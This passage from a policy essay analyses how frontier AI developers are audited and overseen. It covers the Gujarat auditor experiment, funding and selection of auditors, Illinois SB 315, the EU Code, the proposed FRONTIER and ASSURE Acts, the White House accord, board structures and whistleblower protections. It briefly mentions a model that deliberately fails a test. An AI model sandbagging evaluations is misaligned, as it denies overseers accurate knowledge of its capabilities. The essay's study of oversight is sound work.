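The new system therefore reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 of the audit firms worked under both systems, and they reported higher pollution at the plants under the new one. This counts against the argument, made earlier by some researchers, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

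Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system about six months after the last audits, mostly because plants released less water pollution. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. The estimated improvement also depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the estimate to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine. They tentatively put the cost of the new system at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

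The experiment tested all four parts together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A plant could bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody rechecked the work, and an auditor would still profit from a reputation for leniency if plants hired their own auditors.

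### What carries over to a handful of AI companies

Gujarat's auditors filed false reports even though they were certified, served limited terms and could be barred from auditing. Accreditation and rotation alone probably won't keep AI auditors honest either. But nobody has shown that AI evaluators invent results, and METR has published findings unfavorable to the developers it evaluated, so dishonesty may be much less common among AI evaluators.

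The researchers in Gujarat could draw on 42 audit firms in the first year. If a lottery were used to choose an auditor for Anthropic's alignment evidence, there might be only two or three suitable candidates. Each would need months to understand the company, whereas an auditor in Gujarat visited a plant for about a day, three times a year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year when they have a lot to learn about a client.

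AI auditors should earn accuracy bonuses only for facts that somebody can recheck. Rechecks work well for pollution because two people with the same instruments should get similar readings. Two evaluators could likewise rerun Heron's laboratory test or check the date of its release. But two honest, competent auditors may disagree about whether the risk is "low" or "moderate", and a bonus for agreement would encourage them to guess each other's opinions.

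One advantage of a small market is that each auditor has more to lose from a public mistake, even if its clients hire it. Duflo and colleagues add that, judging by recent American history, this incentive isn't enough without regulatory oversight.

The reduction in pollution also depended on a regulator willing to cut off a plant's electricity. It usually gave its harshest penalties to plants far above the limit, and these were the plants that cleaned up. If AI developers face no consequences for failing an audit, better audits might produce more honest reports but change behaviour very little.

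### Changing who pays

In finance, an auditor's independence is often in doubt if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its fees. A firm that audited five frontier developers for equal fees and did nothing else would get 20% from each. Central funding would avoid this problem. A levy of 0.1% of revenue on a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would raise $10 million a year, enough for a very deep audit on the estimates given earlier. But if the developer still chose its auditor, it would decide who received the money. The main objection to central funding is that whoever ran the fund would gain power over auditors. An industry body might underfund harsh auditors, and a government might favour those whose findings suited it.

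The people who rely on an audit could pay for it. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia of companies rated by two credit agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The two ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake. Businesses that use AI in high-stakes work could pay for audits of the models they buy, although each would prefer that the others pay.

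Insurers are an attractive client because they lose money if an auditor misses a serious danger. But the policy limit caps their losses. An insurer that covers Heron's developer for up to $500 million would pay the same for a $500 million accident as for a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to fund a search for the larger danger. Some insurers are already moving to exclude AI harms from their coverage. Brundage and colleagues think insurance fits the operational risks of using AI better than the more uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

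They do not recommend any single way of paying for audits, because there is little evidence, but they want progress by the end of 2026. For audits at AAL-3 and above, they would require someone other than the audited company to pay.

### Changing who chooses

If a regulator or a lottery chose the auditor, auditors would no longer win business by being known for leniency. In the Heron example, the auditor's $2 million in future profit would no longer depend on the client's goodwill. The main objection is that developers would have to open their most sensitive files to a firm that they had not vetted and that might lack the right skills. A regulator could reduce this problem by choosing from a list of qualified firms, appointing each for several years, and letting the developer object for a stated reason, such as the firm's work for a competitor.

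Rotation, which requires companies to change auditors regularly, is a milder version of the same idea. Three former chairmen of the US financial regulator supported it after Enron, but Congress did not adopt it.

### Contracts, job moves and credentials

A company gains less from a narrow audit contract when the terms are published, because readers can see what the contract leaves out. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has a standard, AEF-1, that covers disclosure of who did the work, its scope, limits on access and publication, and financial dependence. OpenAI has published excerpts from its testing agreements. Disclosure takes little effort, and evaluators should adopt it immediately. But it does not remove the conflict of interest, and it relies on readers to notice that conflict.

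Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. California's new law on AI auditors imposes a narrower restriction, barring them from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit, according to CalMatters. The objection to long waits is that many of the best-qualified auditors come from frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could handle a narrow technical task while someone else leads the audit. The lead auditor should hold no shares in the company.

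Accreditation gives an auditor a credential it could lose. It could also show customers which firms are competent, if the accrediting body knows how to judge competence. A lobbyist for the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that a register of auditors without clear standards "will breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. This is a good argument for writing standards before the register opens, but a weaker argument against having a register at all.

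Strict accreditation has the opposite problem. The Forum's eight founding members are all in the United States or Britain, and a few groups like these could end up writing the standards, judging applicants and competing for the work. They might charge more and share the same blind spots, and they would hesitate to criticise each other. Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for organisations that would probably qualify for accreditation, favour a programme with several tiers. They would let people without credentials do limited parts of an audit, and they want to train academics, including graduate students. An entry test, such as finding errors planted in an old audit, would also help because newcomers could pass it without having worked at a frontier developer.

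Someone also has to check the auditors' work. In the United States, the PCAOB does this for the auditors of public companies, and Brundage and colleagues want a similar non-profit for AI. This body could revoke an auditor's credentials, and a government would approve its standards. To reduce the risk that one country or industry controls it, several governments could appoint and remove board members, many of whom would come from outside AI and auditing. The body might give a second auditor the same access as the first and compare their conclusions. If this raised the chance of catching Heron's auditor in a misleading report from 5% to 25%, the auditor's expected cost of issuing one would rise from $500,000 to $2.5 million, more than the future profit.

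A supervisor would make auditors more careful but would not solve the problem. Financial auditors in the US already have one, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), and its inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about auditors who miss details and follow checklists mechanically. A supervisor for AI auditors would also have to hire from the small group of people it was supposed to supervise.

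### Licensed verification organisations

Several American states are considering a system of independent verification organisations, which a government would license to assess AI. Fathom, the non-profit that proposed the idea, argues in *Independent oversight marketplace for AI* that the system would make AI more accountable and trusted, and therefore more widely used. According to a document on the Minnesota House website, the state authorises several expert bodies that are independent of the industry, each body develops technical criteria, and companies can volunteer for certification.

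Companies need a reason to volunteer, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes the reward on offer as some legal immunity for those that prove they follow safety standards. Under an early draft of California's SB 813, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if Heron had a certificate when it injured somebody, a court would have presumed that its developer took reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

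Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version in September 2026. Its official summary mentions no such presumption. By January 2028, a state agency must set up a way to designate and regulate organisations that are expert in assessing AI risks and choosing how to assess them. The agency must also consult working groups on standards. The organisations will report to the agency and the legislature every year.

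Licensing gives verifiers a reason to protect their licences, and competition might produce better methods. But companies that can choose their verifier can still choose the most lenient one. A legal presumption in favour of certified companies would make this worse, because a lenient certificate would then protect a company in court as well as impress its customers. California was right to drop the presumption until someone shows that the certificates are reliable, although developers now have less reason to apply for one.

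### Who can do the work in 2026

In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) complains that the state's law describes "a profession that does not exist". This is fair if a profession needs shared training, exams and standards, but some people already do the work. In January, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialised non-profits and government institutes had a few hundred full-time employees focused on assessing frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which concentrates on deception by models, had 15 to 20. Other organisations doing this work include SecureBio and Transluce, which specialises in models' internal workings. Conventional security auditors are much more common, but few specialise in threats to model weights.

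Auditing organisations have few staff compared with what embedded evaluation requires. If a dozen developers each took six evaluators, as Anthropic has, they would need 72, more than METR and Apollo had combined in January. Brundage and colleagues think the field could probably cover all frontier developers at the lower assurance levels by drawing on large professional firms and universities, but not yet at the highest levels. Stricter independence rules would shrink the pool of auditors further. The risk of lawsuits might also shrink it, since an auditor with little money may refuse to examine a risky model if the developer could sue over a damaging report. Brundage and colleagues would protect auditors who act in good faith, provided victims could still hold someone responsible.

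Assessment organisations are mostly funded by a mixture of philanthropy and payments from frontier developers. Developers also provide some support as free use of their models. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that OpenAI supplied the roughly $400,000 in credits that METR used to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. METR couldn't keep the credits as profit, but how deeply it could investigate depended on how much OpenAI, the company it was investigating, was willing to give. METR also analysed the evidence with a model from the same family as those that carried out the attack, which might share their blind spots. An independent fund could have paid for a competitor's model, but OpenAI would then have had to let a competitor process its confidential records.

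### The case for government auditors

A government could avoid much of this by employing the auditors itself. They would not need to win repeat business or raise money from philanthropists, and they could work with military secrets. Britain's AI Security Institute already has more than 100 technical staff and about £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, CAISI, has much less.

Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public oversight, mainly because governments struggle to match private salaries and keep experts. A regulator that doesn't understand a technology may accept whatever the company tells it. American aviation officials delegated some certification work to Boeing's own employees, a practice Congress limited in 2020 after many people died. Government auditors may also face political pressure, particularly if the developer is a national champion or supplies the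 armed forces.

Private firms could do most of the auditing while the government chose them, collected a levy to pay them and had its own experts recheck a sample of their work. In Gujarat, the engineering colleges that did the rechecks could not compete for the audits they were checking, and the British and American institutes could do similar rechecks. But the institutes depend on agreements with developers, and a company that disliked the rechecks could stop cooperating unless a law gave the institutes a right to continue.

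## Laws and agreements that require an outside audit

As of December 2026, no American law in force requires frontier developers to hire an outside auditor. Illinois will be the first state to require it, starting in January 2028. The European Union's Code of Practice already requires outside testing of some models, and six companies have promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of the year. Stronger proposals in Congress and California have not become law.

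### Illinois's yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Each large frontier developer must hire a third-party auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Illinois defines large frontier developers as California does, by training compute and by revenue above $500 million.

The Illinois statute limits the audit to one section. That section requires companies to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, and send the state summaries of risk from internal use. It also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor checking compliance with the whole section should therefore also consider whether the company's public claims were true.

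The developer picks the auditor and pays for the work. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have shown competence, including experience employing or contracting people who know about frontier model safety, but needs no licence or approval from the state. Nothing stops a developer from replacing a strict auditor after a year, so an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

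Auditors get access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of the company's published documents. The company can require them to read the materials on its premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. The clause doesn't mention staff or computer systems, so the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, could argue that an auditor has no right to interview the manager who approved Heron's release. The auditor could at least disclose the refusal, because the audit report has to describe the methods used and the information reviewed.

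The report must also state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people in charge of the framework have enough power to carry it out. The auditor lists everyone who worked on the audit and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor signs the results.

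The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. The developer writes the summary and makes the redactions, under much the same rules as in California. DLA Piper points out that no state body has an explicit right to the unredacted version. The Attorney General might therefore have to decide whether to sue a company from a report that the company had redacted. Officials could presumably demand the full text in an investigation, but they would need a reason to start one.

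A bad finding has no automatic consequence, and the developer doesn't have to accept the recommendations or delay a release. But breaking its own framework or making a materially false statement is already a violation, for which the Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law firm Cooley warns companies that audit reports may become "roadmaps for regulators". That is a risk for companies, but it is also one of the best reasons to require the reports.

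The same maximum penalties apply to a developer that skips the audit. An audit at AAL-2, the second of the four assurance levels, would cost $1 million or more by the estimates given earlier. If a court treated a missed audit as a single violation, a company might save money by skipping the audit and paying the fine. The bad publicity would probably hurt most large developers more than either the fine or the cost of the audit.

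The statute also sets no deadline for finishing an audit. The 30 days begin when the developer receives the report, so the public might not see the first report until late 2028 or 2029.

### Did Illinois move too early?

The technology industry has some basis for complaining that the audit requirement is premature. The statute requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but nobody has written such standards for frontier AI safety. Cooley notes that an AI audit also involves harder judgements than most companies are used to, such as whether measures to reduce a risk work.

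Defenders of the law can reply that the duty starts almost 18 months after the law was signed, and that the law's scope is fairly modest. Most of the questions are about what a company promised, what it published and when. Accountants already have general standards for checking claims other than financial accounts, such as the international standard ISAE 3000.

This reply works well for the framework and the transparency reports, but less well for the "detailed assessment" of internal controls, because people have not agreed on what counts as good controls at a frontier developer. The first few assessments may be poor, but waiting would probably not produce better ones.

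The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an industry group, made a broader case against third-party audits when it opposed California's SB 813. It argued that companies can manage AI responsibly with established tools such as impact assessments and risk management programmes. These tools may well make a company safer, but the company would be using them on itself, so outsiders would have no more reason to believe the results than they do now.

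### Outside testers under the European Code

The European Code of Practice requires signatories to have independent outside evaluators test their models, in addition to running their own tests. Signatories choose the evaluators, who must have relevant expertise and adequate information security and must agree to protect confidential information.

A company can go without outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is at least as safe, with respect to that risk, as an earlier model that has been through a full assessment. It can also do so if it searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified, but it must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In both cases, it has to justify the lack of outside testing to the European AI Office.

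Both exceptions are reasonable, but a company could misuse them. It decides for itself whether Heron 2 is as safe as Heron, based partly on its own tests, and an outside evaluator may want to check the accuracy of those very tests. The exception for failed searches may apply often, because there are few qualified evaluators. A company that wanted to avoid scrutiny could issue its call for evaluators when the best ones were busy. The AI Office should be suspicious of a company that repeatedly fails to find an evaluator when its competitors succeed.

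After a model's release, the Code also requires signatories to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable public version, its chain of thought where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who publish their findings, as long as the evaluators test responsibly and follow the rules for disclosing weaknesses.

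This requires evaluations of models, not audits of companies. Each signatory assesses for itself, at least once a year, whether it has followed its own framework. An outside evaluator could find that Heron is more dangerous than its developer claimed, but would have no particular reason to check whether staff had released it without the required approval.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act, sponsored by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The 22 July text leaves the bill number and committee blank, and Congress had not passed the bill by early December. Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

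The bill sets separate duties for two groups of developers. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over the previous three years, would need a yearly audit of whether it followed its safety framework. Much of the wording matches the Illinois law, but the bill would also give the auditor a right of access to staff and systems. The Commerce Department would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could no longer pass the audit with a framework that commits it to almost nothing.

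Very large developers, defined as those with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would continuously judge whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards were good enough, including for models the developer used only internally.

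The bill defines "good enough" as a model's anticipated benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose Heron has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster that would cost $5 trillion:

> 0.001 × $5 trillion = $5 billion

On the simplest reading, Heron would be acceptable if its expected benefits were worth $6 billion, even if nearly all of them went to its customers and other people bore most of the risk. A government official would approve each IVO's methods, but it would be better for Congress or the Commerce Department to set a limit on the risk itself.

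The reporting rules are much stronger than those in Illinois. An IVO would report at least every six months, sending its report to the government and the company at the same time. Suppose an IVO reports on 1 March that Heron's filters are too weak. The developer would have until 15 March to tell the IVO how it will fix them. The IVO would then have a week to say whether the plan is adequate. By 31 March, the developer would have to send that opinion to the government and publish a redacted version of the original report. The government could demand the unredacted report and review any redaction it considers too broad.

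If the IVO later learned that its finding was no longer valid, it would have seven days to report this. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have at most 72 hours to alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend work on the model. For less urgent problems, later regulations would specify when a company must make corrections. A developer that broke the rules on access, reporting or publication could be fined up to $1 million a day.

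Developers would still choose their own IVO, so they could look for a lenient one. But an IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. The government could also order extra assessments to check whether a finding could be reproduced, much as the engineering colleges rechecked auditors in Gujarat. Victims of a catastrophe, however, could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury, and would have to prove wilful misconduct. This protection might persuade more firms to apply for licences, but the threat of losing the licence would then be an IVO's main incentive to be rigorous.

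The bill sensibly allows for the shortage of auditors by delaying the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the government licenses the first one with room for a client. But the compliance audits would start a year after the bill became law, whether or not there were enough auditors.

The best commercial argument for mandatory audits is that they impose the same costs on careful and careless developers. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" national safety requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The FRONTIER Act would be mandatory, but it would cover companies based on computing power and money rather than what their models can do. A company's position on a specific bill, particularly on who sees the unredacted report, is more informative than its support for regulation in general.

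### California and other states

OpenAI also supported SB 813 and AB 1405, the two auditing laws that California enacted in September 2026. Neither requires anyone to commission an audit. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes its framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. BSA welcomed amendments in August clarifying that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate an AI system.

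AB 1405 regulates the auditors. California must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from that date only people on the register may carry out audits that a company needs to comply with state law. BSA still opposed both bills, arguing that California was creating its own rules while national and international standards were still developing. That worry is fair for the register, since an auditor who qualifies in one state may have to qualify again in another. Virginia has been more cautious. According to DLA Piper, its SB 384 requires officials to study whether a system of IVOs is feasible.

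A California bill, AB 1, would go much further. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it on 7 December 2026 and summarises it in *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026). Any part of it could change, but as introduced it would have the state assign embedded evaluators to large frontier developers. Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally, and report a wider range of incidents within 24 hours. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders.

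Assigning the evaluators would stop a company from hiring the most lenient one, which neither Illinois nor the FRONTIER Act does. Bauer-Kahan's summary leaves open who would pay the evaluators, how long they would stay and what they could publish. An evaluator chosen by the state but barred from reporting problems to the public would do little to help outsiders judge a company's claims.

The bill also covers some companies that the other measures miss, because its definition of a large developer requires spending more than $100 million a year on frontier research but sets no minimum revenue. A laboratory that spent $2 billion a year and sold nothing would avoid the audits required by Illinois and the FRONTIER Act, but not California's embedded evaluators.

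Congress could block state audit requirements such as those in Illinois's SB 315. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that a separate federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would for three years override state laws on the development of AI models. Nobody has formally introduced that draft. SB 315 lets developers comply by following federal rules instead, but only if state officials find that those rules require audits and incident reports at least roughly equivalent to its own.

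### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the commitment as a continuation of American self-regulation.

Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the companies promised to put technical controls on their models, monitor safety internally, commission independent audits and have their boards oversee the whole system. The accord is voluntary and contains no penalty for a company that breaks it.

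It originally had no dates either, but the White House published some on 3 December, after the companies met with its AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

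Oddly, a company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have any minimum standards for the auditor to check. The board committee may review compliance with standards that are only a few days old. The auditors may help develop the standards, which could improve them, but the auditors would then be judging their own work.

The companies have not agreed on when the audits must finish, what question they will answer or what the auditors may see. The published deadlines also don't require the companies to publish a report or even name the auditor. A company could meet its deadline by hiring an accounting firm on 31 December to read its board minutes and never releasing the result, or by giving a strong technical team access to everything and publishing the team's findings.

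The strongest argument for the accord is speed. Six of the most important AI companies should have auditors about three months after signing, a year before Illinois requires any. Companies can also try different kinds of audit before lawmakers write one into law. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls the accord in many ways a positive step but argues that it leaves important questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, is more critical and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited firms, but the accord does need an answer to her question.

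The companies could provide much of that answer by publishing their auditors' names, the scope of their contracts and the dates they expect reports. Outsiders would then have something to check in January.

### The rules compared

| | Status | Question for the outsider | Who picks the outsider | Access | What the public gets | Consequence of a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Binding from January 2028 | Did the company follow its framework, publish what it had to and avoid false statements? | The developer | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | The developer's summary and a redacted report | None automatically; fines of up to $1 million, then $3 million, for any violation it reveals |
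| EU Code of Practice | In force for signatories, as one way to comply with the binding AI Act | How dangerous is the model? | The developer | The model, including versions with fewer safeguards | Summaries where necessary; evaluators can publish their own findings | The European Commission can demand changes or impose fines |
| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | Proposed | Did the company follow its framework? | The developer | Materials, staff and systems | The developer's summary and a redacted report | Fines of up to $1 million a day for violations |
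| FRONTIER Act, licensed assessment | Proposed | Are the company's safeguards good enough? | The developer, from a licensed list | Materials, staff and systems | The developer's summary and a redacted report | A plan for corrections; an emergency order if catastrophe is imminent |
| California's ASSURE Act | Proposed | Not yet clear | The state | Embedded in the company | Not yet clear | Not yet clear, though the state could issue emergency orders |
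| White House accord | Voluntary | Unspecified | The developer | Unspecified | Unspecified | None |

### Which would expose a false claim?

Take the earlier case that defeats a desk reviewer, in which Heron really scored 61% on the laboratory test but its developer published 41%.

An Illinois auditor could probably detect a false score in a system card by asking for the test log and comparing the two. The auditor's report should then list the false score as a material deviation. But the developer could try to redact it by claiming that publishing it would endanger public safety, and the Attorney General might never see the original. The public would know only that the company had removed part of a finding. If staff had also altered the log, an auditor who couldn't run the model might miss the false score.

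An evaluator under the European Code would instead check the claim by testing Heron. The developer would struggle to explain a result near 61%, even if it had altered the log. But the evaluator would be much less useful if the false claim were about conduct, for example that a safety committee had approved the release when it had never met. The Illinois auditor would be well placed to catch a false claim of that kind.

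The FRONTIER Act's licensed assessors could catch both kinds of falsehood, because they could examine the records, question the staff and test the model. The company also could not edit the report before the government read it. The ASSURE Act might do even better, since the company could not choose the evaluators. Both acts are only proposals, but if they became law in roughly their present form, a developer would find it very difficult to keep up a false claim about a major model for long.

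An audit under the White House accord could expose the false score in early 2027, sooner than any of the American laws could, if the developer had hired a capable auditor and let it publish its findings. A developer that was lying about its score would be the least likely to do this.

Of the rules already passed, the Illinois law best tests what companies do, and the European Code best tests what their models can do. Illinois could improve its law considerably before 2028 with two short amendments. One would set a deadline for finishing each audit, and the other would require the auditor to send the unredacted report to the Attorney General on the day the company receives it.

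## Boards, employees and government bodies as checks

Directors, employees and government officials can check a developer's claims without depending on it for future audit contracts. They differ greatly in what they can see, what they can make the company do, and how easily they can be overruled or removed. A board can order a company to stop a release, but it usually gets its information from the managers it is supposed to oversee.

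### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects. In 2023 it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to help with this. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, the Trust generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. The Trust's stock gives it no right to profits and no vote on other shareholder matters. A company owned by Anthropic's seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors.

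This arrangement protects the board from investors who want faster releases. Anthropic estimated it would keep about $117 billion from its share sale, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), but the new shareholders can't outvote the founders or replace the Trust's directors.

Suppose the trustees thought that Heron, the hypothetical model from earlier sections, was too dangerous to release. Their stock gives them no direct vote on its release. They would have to persuade the directors or replace enough of them, and the board would then have to overrule the chief executive. That might work if they had a month, but if the release were only days away, it would probably go ahead.

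The trustees would also have to learn about the problem in time. Under the original design, described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), they get advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, but a model's release might never come to a board vote. Anthropic says that the trustees advise its board and leadership on critical decisions, especially about AI's risks, but advisers often see only what leaders choose to bring them. It is unclear whether the trustees can demand test logs, question an engineer alone or publish a disagreement. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), says that the agreement governing the Trust was not public in early October.

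The directors are better placed to get evidence. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where the law lets any director inspect a company's books and records for a purpose related to the job. A director elected by the Trust could therefore ask for Heron's test logs even if the chief executive objected.

Directors generally have to keep what they find confidential, but they can make a disagreement public by resigning. If a director of a listed American company resigns over a disagreement about its operations or policies, the company has to report this within four business days and file any letter the director wrote about it. This rule has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading in November. Such a resignation gives outsiders a useful warning, but it also removes the director who objected from the board.

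A majority of the seats also doesn't guarantee a majority of the votes. According to loops, the Trust had the right to fill four of Anthropic's seven board seats in early October, but one of the four was vacant. If the Trust's three directors had opposed a release and the other three had supported it, Dario Amodei could have broken the tie as chief executive. The trustees could have prevented this by filling the seat.

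According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. The Trust is therefore well protected against outside investors but less so against the people who run the company, with whom it is most likely to disagree about a release. One reasonable defence of this override is that the trustees elect their own successors, so without it nobody could correct a terrible decision. The founders would also need employees' support, which might be hard to get if the trustees had good evidence that Heron was dangerous. But many employees own shares, and a cancelled release could cost them money.

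The founders lose their special voting power once their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. Mowshowitz expects the Trust to run Anthropic after that, but thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. One of the trustees is Ben Bernanke, who led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis. Vas Narasimhan, one of the directors the Trust elected, has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, as Anthropic noted when he joined. That experience is probably good preparation for deciding whether safety evidence is strong enough, but it is less useful for noticing that a model has deliberately failed a test. The Trust could get technical help independent of management if Anthropic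 let its embedded evaluators report to the trustees as well.

### OpenAI's safety committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a more direct role in releases. In September 2024 OpenAI said that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee would belong to the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and could halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allowed it. The chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, would sit on the foundation's board but only observe the company's board meetings.

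In principle, the committee is better placed than Anthropic's Trust to stop Heron, because it doesn't have to replace anyone first. But it was not fully separate from the company, since the foundation's board oversaw it and in 2025 most of that board's members were also company directors.

The power to halt releases also achieves little if the committee relies on briefings from people who want to release the model. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had divided the work of its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told TNW that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026). Making one person responsible for all these areas may make decisions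 clearer, but the committee should also question the research leaders without Jain present.

If the committee objects only in private, outsiders can't tell whether it often wins concessions or approves everything. For each major release, OpenAI could publish the date the committee met, the kinds of evidence it saw and whether any member dissented. The companies that signed the White House accord could do the same for the board committees they aim to set up.

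### What employees can reveal

Employees can reveal things that nobody thought to show an auditor or a director. If Heron's developer leaves a release off the list it gives an auditor, the engineer who shipped it still knows about it. Employees also see early drafts of a risk report and can tell whether somebody softened it.

The number of people who know a secret matters a lot. If n employees know about an untested release and each independently has a chance p of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is:

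> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 20 employees independently has a 5% chance of reporting a problem, the chance that at least one reports it is 64%. If fear of dismissal cuts each person's chance to 1%, that falls to 18%. In practice, employees influence each other, so one public dismissal could discourage all 20.

Employees can also be wrong. Most see only part of a company, and someone with a grievance may describe an ordinary mistake as a cover-up. An employee's report is therefore most useful when it goes to somebody who can get the records and check it.

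### Legal protection for whistleblowers

California's SB 53 gives special protection to employees in the state whose job includes assessing or managing catastrophic risk. Kodama and Chen explain that a developer may not punish these employees for reporting information if they have reasonable cause to believe it shows a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a supervisor, or a colleague in a similar role who can investigate. The developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to forbid such reports.

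A large developer must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company, and must update them monthly on its investigation. An older California law protects every other employee in the state who tells the government or a suitable person in the company about a suspected violation of any law.

SB 53's list of who can receive protected reports leaves out journalists and outside evaluators such as METR. To be protected, most employees must also suspect that their company broke a law, which is hard if its safety framework is too vague to violate. An engineer who reported that Heron's developer had broken a purely voluntary promise might have no protection unless the company had also made a false statement about it. Employees in other states must rely on other protections.

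Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about severe risks. They must also remind their workers of their whistleblower policy every year. Since August 2026, employees whose contracts fall under EU law have had enforceable protection under the EU's Whistleblowing Directive, and the European AI Office takes reports through an online tool. The directive can also protect people who go public, for example if the authorities failed to act or the danger is imminent, but it does little for employees in the United States with American contracts.

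American federal law protects employees of listed companies who report securities fraud to their supervisors or federal officials. Since November, this has covered Anthropic employees who reasonably believe that the company misled investors about its safeguards. The law less clearly protects employees who report a danger that the company never lied about. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, proposed wider protection for employees and contractors nationwide, including those who report a substantial and specific danger to public safety.

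### The dismissals at OpenAI

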